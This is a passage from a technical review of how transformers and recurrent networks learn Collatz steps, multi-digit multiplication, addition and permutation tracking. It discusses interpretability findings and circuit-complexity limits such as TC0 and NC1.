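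These levels arise because each combination of loop lengths $k$ and $k'$ occurs once in $2^{k+k'}$ odd numbers. A quarter of all inputs have $k = k' = 1$. The base-3 network applied the formula for this case, $(3n+1)/4$, to every input. This gives the correct answer of 7 for 9, but gives 10 instead of 5 for 13 because the formula halves one time too few. The next combination to be learned, $k = 2$ and $k' = 1$, adds an eighth of the inputs and brings accuracy to 37.5%. For each combination, a network was either almost always right or almost always wrong.

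Most errors had the same form as the one for 13. The network used the right formula with loop lengths that were too small, usually the largest it had learned. In odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were the correct answer multiplied by exactly 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of 2. Charton and Narayanan conclude that the hard part was working out how many times to repeat the arithmetic, rather than the arithmetic itself.

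They also deny that the networks rely on shortcuts, since the groups of inputs correspond to a real mathematical property of the sequence. That is a fair objection to calling the results superficial, but even the best networks fit the definition of a heuristic used here. The base-24 network was always wrong on numbers whose binary form ends in 11 or more ones. Only about one odd number in a thousand is like this, so the network could fail on all of them and still score 99.7%. A network that had learned to repeat a step until a condition is met would not have such a limit.

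The base matters because the loop lengths depend on the number's last binary digits. In base 16, the last digit determines the last four binary digits, and in base 24 it determines the last three. In an odd base, finding even the last two requires a weighted sum of all the digits, a task much like parity, so it is surprising that some odd-base networks exceeded 80%.

Charton and Narayanan tested whether networks can learn to convert numbers between bases, which would explain their Collatz results. Almost all the networks failed unless the two bases were closely related, like 4 and 2. Networks trained to output only $k$ and $k'$ also did badly. In odd bases, they always output the most common pair, $k = k' = 1$, although networks trained on the full task in odd bases had learned to distinguish several pairs. Charton and Narayanan suggest that training gets stuck on this easy solution, and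 that the full task has no equally easy one.

Adding more examples with long upward loops had mixed effects, although a similar change had greatly improved results on common divisors. Accuracy on the test sample rose from 99.7% to 100% in base 24 but fell to almost zero in odd bases, where the networks apparently needed the many easy cases to learn anything. How these networks extract the binary ending from the digits of an odd base remains unexplained.

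## Multi-digit multiplication: easy ends and a hard middle

Long multiplication, as taught in school, is an exact algorithm for numbers of any length. It multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, adds up the products that belong in the same column, and carries the excess into the next column. For 127 × 82 it runs as follows.

| Column | Products | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
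|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×2 = 14 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 2×2 + 7×8 = 60 | 1 | 61 | 1 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 1×2 + 2×8 = 18 | 6 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Thousands | 1×8 = 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 10,414. Its last digit depends only on the 7 and the 2. Its first two digits follow from a rough estimate, since 130 × 80 is 10,400. (Such estimates can fail near round numbers: 127 × 78 is only 9,906.)

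Neither method gives the hundreds digit, which depends on five of the six products. If the 2 in 127 were illegible, there would be ten possible answers, from 107 × 82 = 8,774 to 197 × 82 = 16,154. They all end in 4 but have nine different hundreds digits, so the best guess at the hundreds digit is right two times in ten. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is wrong only in the hundreds digit.

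In general, number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call them $a_i$ and $b_j$. Digit $k$ of the product, $c_k$, and the carry $r_k$ out of its column are

$$c_k = (s_k + r_{k-1}) \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{s_k + r_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$$

For two four-digit numbers, the fullest column has four products, and the carry out of it can reach 35.

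Multiplication also contains parity as a special case. The product 1011 × 1111 is 1,123,221, and its middle digit, 3, is the number of ones in 1011. For longer strings, zeros inserted between the digits leave room for the carries. As with primality, this rules out AC0 circuits, and therefore single-pass transformers of fixed precision, but not more precise transformers.

### Why addition is easier

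AC0 circuits can add two numbers. The carry in such a sum is never more than 1, and it rarely travels far. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more always sends a carry to the left, and one whose digits add up to 8 or less never does, whatever happens to its right. A column passes on an incoming carry only when its digits add up to exactly 9, which happens in one column out of ten if the digits are random.

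A good heuristic for finding one digit of a sum is therefore to look only at its own column and the two columns to the right, assuming no carry comes from further away. With random digits, this gets 99.5% of the digits right and roughly nine in ten 20-digit sums entirely right. It fails when the two columns to the right each add up to 9 and a carry reaches them from further right. In 4,445 + 5,555 = 10,000, for instance, the carry from the last column changes all the digits to its left.

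Carries are larger in multiplication than in addition, so cutting off the carry chain causes more errors. In the product of two random four-digit numbers, the carries into the two middle columns average about 6 and 8. An incoming carry of 6 changes the next carry about 60% of the time, compared with 10% for a carry of 1 in addition.

### Right at both ends

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested several language models on multiplication. To predict which parts of an answer a model could get right without the full computation, they measured how much knowing a few input digits reduces the uncertainty about each output digit. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, knowing the last digit of each removes all uncertainty about the last digit of the product, but only 10% of the uncertainty about the tens digit. Knowing the first digit of each removes 79% of the uncertainty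 about the product's first digit. For the four digits in the middle, no pair of input digits removes more than 1%.

OpenAI's GPT-4, given a few solved examples without written steps, did about as well as these figures suggest:

| Digits in each number | Whole answer | First two digits | Last digit | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 56% | 99% | 100% | 69% |
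| 4 | 3% | 99% | 100% | 56% |
| 5 | 0% | 98% | 86% | 63% |

The results in the right-hand column do not support well Dziri and colleagues' claim that the last two digits are among the surface patterns models pick up. The last two digits of the product depend only on the last two digits of each number, however long the numbers are, but GPT-4 still got them wrong in more than a third of the four-digit and five-digit problems. Evidently it already had difficulty with the tens column, which requires adding two products and a carry.

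The researchers also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, most of the possible problems up to a chosen size. It then solved nearly all new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones. They continued the training long after the score had levelled off, at a cost of $50,000, but this did not help.

To explain the pattern, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a *computation graph*, in which every intermediate value is a point with arrows from the values it depends on. For 7 × 49, the graph starts with 7 × 9 = 63, which gives the digit 3 and a carry of 6. Then 7 × 4 = 28 plus the carry gives 34, and writing the 3 after the 34 gives 343. A fragment of the graph is one value and everything that leads up to it. The team counted how often the fragments of each test problem had occurred in the training data. Fragments of problems that GPT-3 solved had occurred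 far more often than fragments of problems it got wrong.

Their hypothesis is that transformers match fragments of calculations they have seen instead of learning the general procedure. One version of GPT-3, whose training data included written steps, was tested on four-digit by two-digit products, a size it had not trained on. In 82.3% of the cases where its answer was right, its steps contained at least one error, so it cannot have derived all of these answers from the steps it wrote.

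The evidence from fragment counts is only correlational. Common fragments may also be simpler, with many zeros for example, and the team could not inspect the models' internals to see what they computed. The paper also argues theoretically that small errors compound. If each step fails independently with probability $\epsilon$, then $n$ steps all succeed with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is 37% for 100 steps with a 1% error rate. This argument applies to any unreliable calculator and sets no lower limit on $\epsilon$, so it cannot show that a transformer must fail at four digits.

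### What direct training misses

Small transformers can multiply four-digit numbers in a single pass. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared two networks of the same design, with two layers and four attention heads per layer. They trained one on problems and answers alone. The other's examples initially included the partial products and running sums as well, but after each round of training the researchers deleted eight more symbols from the beginning of these steps, until only the problem and answer remained.

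The network that had internalized its steps got every test problem right. The directly trained network got about 81% of the digits right but fewer than 1% of the whole answers, and a 12-layer version did no better. The directly trained network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one almost immediately, then the hundreds digit. Its error on the other four digits stopped falling long before training ended.

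Bai and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one input digit at a time and measuring the effect on each output digit. In the successful network, each output digit responded to all the input digits it depends on, but in the other, the middle output digits did not respond to some of those inputs. The researchers also tried to read the column total including the carry, $s_k + r_{k-1}$, from each network's internal values with a linear formula. This total determines both the output digit and the next carry. The formula worked much better on the successful network.

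The successful network has two layers. In the first, each head attends to one digit from each number and stores information about their product at the current position. To produce the hundreds digit, the network needs products that are spread over earlier positions, including the products from lower columns that determine the carry. Heads in the second layer collect them from those positions.

The researchers then fixed the direct training, still without written steps, by adding a second training target. It required that a linear formula be able to recover $s_k + r_{k-1}$ from the output of two second-layer heads. The two-layer network then reached 99%. As with Shaw and colleagues' parity networks, the network could already represent a solution, and training found it once it had a signal about intermediate values. However, this signal is specific to multiplication, and supplying it requires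 knowing the algorithm. Bai and colleagues tested only four-digit numbers, so their result does not show that the network learned a method that works for other lengths.

### Spaces, grids and the order of learning

A much simpler change, putting spaces between digits, can also make direct training work. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers on a million four-digit problems, chosen so that problems with many carries were as common as those with few. With spaces, three networks got 89%, 80% and 78% of the answers right. Without spaces, the one network they trained got 1%.

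Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space gives the network a position it can devote to preparing the next digit. Without one, the position that holds a digit must also predict the digit after it. They have not ruled out other explanations, such as the extra computation that additional positions allow. But the result shows that the usual training signal can be enough to learn the long-range links that Bai and colleagues found missing.

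The networks again learned the outermost digits first and the middle ones last. The carry appears as an angle on a ring, at the space just before the digit it affects. To check that the network uses this value, the researchers replaced the vector before the thousands digit in one problem with the vector from another, at the fifth of six layers. The two problems nearly always had the same column sum but different carries, 10 and 5. In 84% of cases, the network then produced the digit that the other carry would give. Because the column sums matched, the vector might instead hold the sum and carry already added together. The remaining errors were almost always off by one, as expected if the network's carry value were slightly off.

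So the network computes something very like the carries of long multiplication, but not reliably. This makes it hard to classify as either a heuristic or an algorithm. Its errors do not come from ignoring part of the input, but they are concentrated in the middle digits, where the carries are largest.

The individual products seem to cause little trouble. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network that wrote out single-digit products correctly but scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication, because it had to sum as many as nine numbers in one step at the end. The paper concludes that six layers are too few for such a sum. Satariyan and colleagues' networks also had six layers and summed as many as four products and a carry for each digit, so the number of layers may not be the whole explanation.

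Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, doubts that multiplication needs long-range links. Wei places the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid and repeatedly applies the same small network to every cell and its neighbours. Products move diagonally into the right column, and carries move up one place at a time. The network has 321 parameters. After training on numbers of two to six bits, it correctly multiplied every pair tested, up to 4,096 bits.

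Wei concludes that the long-range dependency is a "mirage" created by writing the numbers in a line and processing them all at once. This is a fair point about the task, but it does not make the problem easier for a transformer in a single pass. On the grid, the model starts with all the products, is trained on the correct result of every step, and needs more steps for longer numbers. Transformers that Wei trained on the same grid learned each step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

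The order in which networks learn digits also depends on more than how hard each digit is to compute. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. The networks learned the highest digit first and the units digit last, even though the units digit needs no carry. Writing the answer backwards, with the units first, did not change this order. In the same paper, networks trained to multiply a long number by a single digit learned the units digit among the first, and the rest mostly from the highest digit down.

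The difference arises because the last digit of one factor gives partial information about the last digit of the product. An even last digit guarantees an even product, and a last digit of zero guarantees that the product ends in zero. By Dziri and colleagues' measure, knowing one factor's last digit removes 22% of the uncertainty about the product's last digit. In a sum of random numbers, as with parity, knowing one number's last digit gives no information about the last digit of the answer.

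The highest digit of a sum offers partial information because large inputs make large sums. Zhao and colleagues argue that once a network can predict this digit, it has some information about the carry, which makes the next digit down easier to learn. They tested this by replacing the highest digit of every answer in the training data with a random one. The networks then learned hardly any of the lower digits. The same happened when the answers were left correct but the networks got no training signal for the highest digit.

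### Three accounts of addition inside language models

Unlike these small networks, which learned arithmetic from arithmetic problems alone, large language models learn it from general text. Three research groups have described how large language models add short numbers, and their accounts seem incompatible.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe a "bag of heuristics" in four open models, chiefly Meta's Llama3-8B. They used problems whose numbers the models read as single symbols. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to account for most of the performance. For 91% of these neurons, the researchers could name a simple pattern that activates the neuron, such as an even first number or a result within a certain range. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises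 the probability of every answer in that range. For 226 − 68, that includes the correct answer, 158, and many wrong ones, and other neurons narrow the choice.

When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. They conclude that the models neither memorise the answers nor use an algorithm.

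Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, do see an algorithm, in two of the same models and a close relative of a third. They found that the models represent a number $a$ roughly by the values

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The first value places the number on a line. Each pair of sine and cosine places it on a circle that repeats after $T$ steps, so 36 and 86 share a point on the circle for $T = 10$. Adding means moving around the circle, as on a clock. On the circle for 10, adding 36 and 59 means moving six steps and then nine more, which ends at 5. On the circle for 100, the same sum ends at 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, compared with 36 degrees on the circle for 10, so a model with slightly imprecise values needs the circles with smaller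 $T$ to get the last digit right.

In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, attention moves the two numbers to the last position. The small networks in layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with fitted waves of the four periods, which preserved about 75% of the performance.

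Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude adds numbers along parallel paths, one of which estimates the size of the answer while another determines its last digit. The blogger ht0324, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports that the second path includes entries like those in a lookup table. One entry responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. If the estimate for 36 + 59 is off by less than five, the final 5 leaves 95 as the only possible answer.

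Comparing what each group measured resolves much of the disagreement. The circles for 2, 5 and 10 determine only the last digit, since numbers with the same last digit, such as 4 and 14, have the same position on all three. The line and the circle for 100 give the number's size. Claude's two paths therefore correspond to a natural division of the values that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, although nobody has shown that Claude uses the same values. The interpretability company Goodfire also describes a model that adds numbers using circles for 2, 5 and 10 in parallel.

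The neurons are also consistent with this account. A neuron that takes input from the circle for 2 responds to even numbers, and one that takes input from the circle for 100 can respond to a continuous range. Nikankin and colleagues would classify both as heuristics. They accept that such wave-like features exist but consider them only part of the mechanism.

Researchers still disagree about how the models get from two numbers to their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use an identity such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, which holds for every pair of numbers. They could not find this computation in the model, and they acknowledge that the clock method may be one of several working together. If many neurons instead each handle some of the pairs, the result could look like the clock method even though it comes from a collection of partial rules.

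The models' mistakes provide some evidence but don't settle the question. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J scored 80.5% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%, so neither carries out an exact method flawlessly. Nikankin and colleagues found that slightly more neurons applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong, whereas a patchwork with holes should fail where too few neurons apply. The neurons' combined support for the right answer was weaker on those problems. Imprecise clock arithmetic could produce the same pattern.

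Neither study shows how these models add 20-digit numbers. A model that reads each number as a single symbol never has to carry between symbols. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that read one digit at a time may work differently.

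## Tracking objects through a sequence of swaps

In this task, a network reads a list of rearrangements of a few objects and outputs the objects' final order. With two objects, the only possible change is a swap, so the task is the same as parity. With three or more, the order of the changes also matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BCA, while making the same swaps in reverse order gives CAB.

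The exact algorithm tracks the current order of the objects and updates it after every step. Three objects have six possible orders, and five have 120. In most experiments, each step is a random rearrangement that may move several objects at once, and the network has to output the order after every step.

As with parity, a rule that misses one step can only guess. If all 120 rearrangements of five objects are equally likely, its guess is right one time in 120. But a network that reads every step can rule out half of the final arrangements by working out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which does not depend on the order of the steps. Guessing among the remaining arrangements is right one time in 3 with three objects and one time in 60 with five.

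### Why five objects are harder than three

If three objects sit at the corners of a triangle, each of their six rearrangements turns the triangle by zero, one or two corners and may also flip it, which reverses the direction of later turns. A network can therefore count the flips before each step, add the turns that follow an even number of flips, subtract those that follow an odd number, and take the remainder after division by 3. This takes a fixed number of counting operations whatever the length of the sequence, so the three-object task is in TC0.

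No such method is known for five objects. In 1986, David Barrington proved that the five-object task is complete for NC1, the class of problems solvable by logarithmic-depth circuits. The task is itself in NC1, and very simple circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it.

Barrington's proof uses rearrangements to evaluate logical formulas. Given two rearrangements, $a$ and $b$, and two conditions, $x$ and $y$, it applies $a$ if $x$ holds, then $b$ if $y$ holds, then undoes $a$ if $x$ holds, then undoes $b$ if $y$ holds. If either condition fails, the steps cancel and the objects return to their original order. If both hold, the objects end up in a new order, provided that doing $a$ then $b$ gives a different result from doing $b$ then $a$. The final order then shows whether "$x$ and $y$" is true.

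For larger formulas, $x$ and $y$ can themselves be the results of such sequences. With three objects, this nesting fails at the second level, because the four moves together always rotate the three objects, and rotations give the same result in any order. With four objects, it fails one level later, but with five, suitable rearrangements exist at every level. Each level makes the sequence four times as long, so a formula of logarithmic depth needs only polynomially many steps.

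A transformer with a fixed number of layers and about log $n$ bits of precision cannot track five objects through swap sequences of every length unless the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 are equal, which most theorists doubt. Merrill and colleagues show that the same limit applies to following a chess game, by constructing a sequence of twelve legal moves that swaps two black pieces. Their proof assumes that the text gives only the starting and target square of each move. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

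### Combining neighbours in pairs

The limit applies to models with a fixed number of layers, and a number that grows slowly with the length of the sequence is enough to track the objects. In the following example, each rearrangement is written as the order it produces from ABC, so BCA means "move the first object to the end".

| Round | Rearrangements still to combine |
|---|---|
| Start | BAC, BCA, CBA, ACB, CAB, BAC, ACB, BCA |
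| 1 | ACB, CAB, ACB, CBA |
| 2 | BAC, BCA |
| 3 | ACB |

In each round, the network merges neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, replacing each pair with a single rearrangement that has the same effect. Eight steps take three rounds, 100 steps take seven, and 1,000 take ten. This method, called an *associative scan*, works because the steps can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. The network can combine the second half of the list before it has computed the result of the first half, because a rearrangement can be applied to any starting order.

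Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can use this method for every *automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states in which the current state and the next symbol determine the new state. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length, but many automata need only a fixed number. Krohn and Rhodes proved that every automaton can be broken into simpler parts, and a fixed number of layers is enough if each part is either a counter that wraps around or a memory cell that a symbol can overwrite. The automaton for tracking five objects has a part of neither type.

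Some automata have even shallower solutions. Two layers are enough to track an object that moves left or right along a corridor of any length with a wall at each end. The first layer adds up the moves, and the second finds the last time the object touched a wall. In networks trained on this task, Liu and colleagues found attention heads that picked out these moments.

They also trained transformers on 100-step sequences for 19 automata. The table gives the best accuracy in 20 runs, averaged over all positions.

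| Task | 3 layers | 6 layers | 8 layers | 13 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three objects | 47.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Four objects | 22.0% | 44.8% | 72.5% | 99.9% |
| Five objects, even rearrangements only | 32.5% | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Five objects | 14.6% | 28.4% | 51.8% | 99.3% |

The theoretical boundary between four and five objects does not appear in these results. The four-object task has a solution of fixed depth, yet the networks needed almost as many layers for it as for five objects. Tracking even rearrangements of five objects is already NC1-complete, but seven layers, the number of rounds the scan needs for 100 steps, were enough for 100% accuracy. However, the tasks also differed in other ways. The networks saw three different moves in the even five-object task and eight in the full one, and Liu and colleagues note that tasks with more possible orders also give more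 informative labels.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on parity and bracket matching at length 40 and tested them at lengths up to 128. The transformers were highly accurate at length 40, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer sequences, while an LSTM stayed perfect. Randomly shifting the position labels during training improved the transformers' accuracy a lot, but not to the LSTM's level. On the five-object task, the transformers also became less accurate when the training data gave the correct order at only some of the steps, but the LSTM did not.

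Liu and colleagues blame the intermediate values that shallow solutions need, such as counts in parity that did not appear in training. A network that updates the state one move at a time only has to learn what each move does to each state.

### Two methods in trained language models

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside trained models to see which method the models used. They generated a million sequences of 100 random rearrangements, for three objects and for five, and trained on 90% of them. Most of their tests used Pythia-160M, a small open language model already trained on ordinary text.

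The models consistently learned one of two methods: some used the pairwise scan, and others first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, then used a scan to find the rest of the answer. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model followed the objects one step per layer. They also found no evidence that any model used a fully parallel method, although such a method exists for three objects.

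The researchers used *patching* to tell the two methods apart. They changed only the first rearrangement in a sequence and ran the model on the altered version. At a chosen layer, they replaced the internal vectors at the first few positions with those from the original sequence, then checked whether the model gave the original answer.

In a scan over eight steps, information about the first step reaches position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two, and position 8 after three. Restoring the beginning of the sequence therefore helps only if the restored part includes that position, so the necessary length doubles with every layer. Some models showed this pattern on all pairs of sequences.

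The parity-first models showed it only when both sequences had the same parity. When the parities differed, restoring positions in the middle layers recovered part of the original answer but left the parity wrong. By then, an earlier layer had passed the altered sequence's parity to the last position.

The second method, *probing*, trained a simple linear classifier to read a quantity from the model's internal vectors. In both groups, classifiers at deeper layers could read the final order for longer sequences. In the parity-first models, the classifier could also read the parity in early layers, long before the full order. Around the second layer of one parity-first model tracking three objects, it gave the correct order a probability of about one third, as expected if it could read only the parity. In the scan models, the parity became readable only at the last layer or not at all.

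Probing and patching always classified each model the same way, and the attention patterns were consistent with that classification. The parity-first models had early heads that attended mainly to rearrangements made of an odd number of swaps, which are the ones to count to compute parity. With three objects, the clearest such head favoured these rearrangements at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3.3% for the highest-scoring head in a scan model. With five objects, the figures were 83.6% and 5.9%.

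Both groups were almost perfect up to about the training length and then dropped steeply, but the scan models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-first models did. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%. In the scan models, this length was the same for the parity and the full order. In the parity-first models, the parity stayed correct for longer, so the step that failed first was the one that works out the rest of the order. In another experiment, the researchers gradually lengthened the training sequences. After training on the first 25 steps, the scan models also worked at 50, but the parity-first models did not.

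The triangle suggests that the remaining step is difficult because the effect of a turn depends on whether the number of flips before it is odd or even, so a network cannot combine the remaining information without using the parity again. In the parity-first models for three objects, the six orders formed the corners of a triangular prism. Parity determined which triangular end an order was on, and the rest of the answer determined which corner. The orders that shared an edge of the prism varied between runs. Li and colleagues suspect that the models partly memorised how to combine these corners.

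Parity alone is a heuristic for this task because it only narrows down the answer. The whole parity-first method would be an algorithm if the network carried out both parts exactly. The method was weak on long sequences because the network learned the other part badly, although the parity heuristic was reliable. Li and colleagues also caution that their tests check for patterns each method must produce, and other methods might produce the same patterns.

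### Steering the choice

Changing only the order of the training examples could change which method a model learned. The architecture and the starting weights also mattered, while model size had little effect. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the methods. Pythia models tended to learn the scan if they had already trained on text, and the parity-first method if they started from random weights.

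Parity-first and scan models could be told apart early in training. Parity-first models learned the parity for all 100 steps before they learned the full order, while scan models improved on both together. Scan models usually learned faster and ended with a lower error.

Li and colleagues then used a preliminary task to influence which method the models learned. After first being trained to output only the parity, GPT-2 and Pythia models went on to learn the parity-first method. This included pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the scan.

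Models starting from random weights always learned the scan if they were first trained to predict the next word in artificial documents designed to push them towards it. The only words in these documents were the six rearrangements of three objects. Each document mixed a few of four "topics", and each topic favoured certain words. A second set of topics had the same effect, but documents of uniformly random words did not change the proportion of models that learned each method. The experiment does not show why training on documents with topics discourages the use of parity.

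Starting with short sequences was less effective. Li and colleagues expected parity to be less useful on short sequences, so they trained GPT-2 on 10 steps before moving on to 25, 50 and 100. Two of five runs learned the scan and three learned the parity-first method, which is about the usual split.

### Recurrent networks that give up order

A recurrent network can run the exact algorithm by storing the current order in its memory and updating it at every step. Ordinary recurrent networks are slow to train, however, because each update passes through a nonlinear function, which forces training to process the symbols one after another.

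*Linear* recurrent networks avoid this. Their update is

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + B(x_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the memory and the matrix $A$ determines how the old memory changes. Two successive updates combine into one update of the same form. The associative scan therefore works here too, and it is one of the methods that allow training to process a whole sequence in parallel. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba belong to this family.

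Merrill and colleagues extended the TC0 limit of transformers to other models, including S4 and Mamba. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, so combining the steps only requires powers of that matrix. Mamba's matrices depend on the input but are diagonal, so each number in the memory has its own multiplier and does not mix with the others. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, whereas the result of a series of rearrangements depends on the order.

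Their experiments compared three tasks with 60 possible states each, so that the number of states could not explain differences in the results. The first task used the even rearrangements of five objects, and its result depended on their order. The second also depended on order but lies in TC0, and the third was addition modulo 60. A one-layer recurrent network solved all three at every length tested. On the two order-dependent tasks, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, and transformers often needed the most.

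Merrill and colleagues leave open two possible explanations for the result on the intermediate task. These architectures may be unable to represent a fixed-depth solution, even though suitable circuits exist, or training may fail to find one.

They also tried a version of S4 in which the input determines the whole matrix. The matrix can then rearrange the numbers in memory exactly, and multiplying such matrices combines the rearrangements. One layer solved the tasks at all lengths tested, and a scan can still combine the steps in parallel. But multiplying full matrices takes a lot of computation, and Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, call the amount needed to train large models prohibitive.

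### A minus sign that makes parity possible

Mamba's original design could not even track parity. Sarrof and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to the allowed range of the multipliers and showed that negative values can solve it. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, extended this result to networks with non-diagonal matrices and tested it on trained networks. For a general matrix, the relevant values are its *eigenvalues*, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors in certain directions. A negative eigenvalue also reverses the vector's direction.

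On a string of ones, the correct answer alternates between odd and even. If the network's memory is a single number that it multiplies by the same factor between 0 and 1 at every step, the memory moves steadily in one direction. Once the differences between steps are smaller than the network's precision, odd and even counts are stored as the same value. With a factor of exactly 1, the network can count the ones, but the count eventually becomes too large to store exactly. With a factor of −1, the memory can alternate between two values indefinitely.

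Grazzi and colleagues proved that a finite-precision linear recurrent network needs at least one negative or non-real eigenvalue to track parity at every length. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) adds that the multiplier applied to the memory must also depend on the input, because a 1 has to flip the memory and a 0 has to leave it unchanged.

The remedy was to extend the range of the multipliers from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], which adds no computation. Grazzi and colleagues trained the networks on strings of up to 40 bits and tested them on strings of 40 to 256 bits. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Mamba's best score in three runs rose from 0.000 to 1.000. For DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network whose matrices are not diagonal, it rose from 0.017 to 1.000. A transformer scored 0.022. The modified networks also trained stably as language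 models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and performed about as well as the originals.

The same change allows DeltaNet to track swaps. Its matrix is $I - \beta kk^\top$, where $I$ leaves the memory unchanged, $k$ is a vector of length 1 and $\beta$ was originally limited to between 0 and 1. If $k$ is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, then $\beta = 1$ replaces two numbers with their average, which erases the difference between them. With $\beta = 2$, the matrix is a reflection that swaps the two numbers.

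A one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the five-object task when each step was at most one swap. Even a five-layer model with the original range worked only slightly beyond the training length of 32. When the steps could be any of the 120 rearrangements, no model got whole sequences of 30 steps right. Spreading each rearrangement over four input symbols helped a five-layer DeltaNet reach about 50 rearrangements.

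### The price of harder rearrangements

Rearranging five objects can take up to four swaps, so a network that makes one reflection per symbol needs either more layers or more reflections. Siems and colleagues trained one-layer versions of DeltaProduct, which makes several reflections per symbol, on sequences of up to 128 steps and tested them on up to 512. The models needed two reflections per symbol to track three objects reliably beyond the training length, and four to track five objects. Running time grows in proportion to the number of reflections.

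Tracking four objects needed only two reflections, although the general construction uses three. The 24 rearrangements of four objects correspond to the 24 rotations of a cube, and any of these rotations can be made from two reflections. The trained network used this correspondence. In one head, $\beta$ was close to 2 for both reflections on all 24 rearrangements, and three dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variation in the vectors $k$. Two reflections were also enough for the even rearrangements of five objects, which correspond to the rotations of a dodecahedron.

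Adding layers was a poor substitute for using more reflections per symbol. With one reflection per symbol, a five-layer model could not learn the four-object task. A two-layer model did badly on three objects, although Siems and colleagues proved that two layers can represent an exact solution.

Later designs balance expressive power against computation in other ways. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) divides the memory into blocks and allows full mixing only within each block. With moderate block sizes, this network solved the tasks for two to five objects, as an LSTM did, and outperformed DeltaNet and DeltaProduct in the same comparison. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) uses a nonlinear update, a ratio of two linear expressions. Combining two such updates gives another of the same form, so the scan still works, and the network solved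 the task with even rearrangements of five objects at a fixed depth.

Full five-object tracking remains harder to learn. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) reports low accuracy for all the recurrent models it tested on this task when trained on sequences of length 128 and tested at length 512. Limited numerical precision does not explain the difficulty. *Yggdrasil* (2026) gives a construction that stores five objects as the numbers −2 to 2 and permutes them with exact integer arithmetic. Every stored number fits into 8 bits, so no rounding error builds up at any length. Suitable weights therefore exist, but training may not find them.

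Another approach keeps a nonlinear network but avoids training the final model step by step. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) first trains a recurrent teacher one symbol at a time. A second network of the same kind then learns from the teacher's stored internal states, so all its positions can be trained in parallel. After training on five-object sequences of up to 16 steps, the second network scored 96% at 32 steps and 65% at 64. This version still requires sequential training for the teacher.

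A model that solves these tasks may still track objects poorly in ordinary text. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) considers even the five-object task too close to solved to distinguish future recurrent designs. It also points out that the task has a fixed set of places and fully specified changes, while text is often less definite. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) examines the case in which each rearrangement happens only with some probability. A linear network can track $n$ objects with $n-1$ numbers if every change is certain, but it needs $n!$ numbers to keep the probability of every possible order, which for five objects means 120 numbers instead of 4.

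Processing text also requires looking up details from far back, which is difficult with a fixed-size memory. *T^2MLR* (2026) therefore feeds the outputs of a transformer's middle layers back into later positions. It tests this model on a task that alternates between tracking five objects and looking up a stored item that depends on their order.

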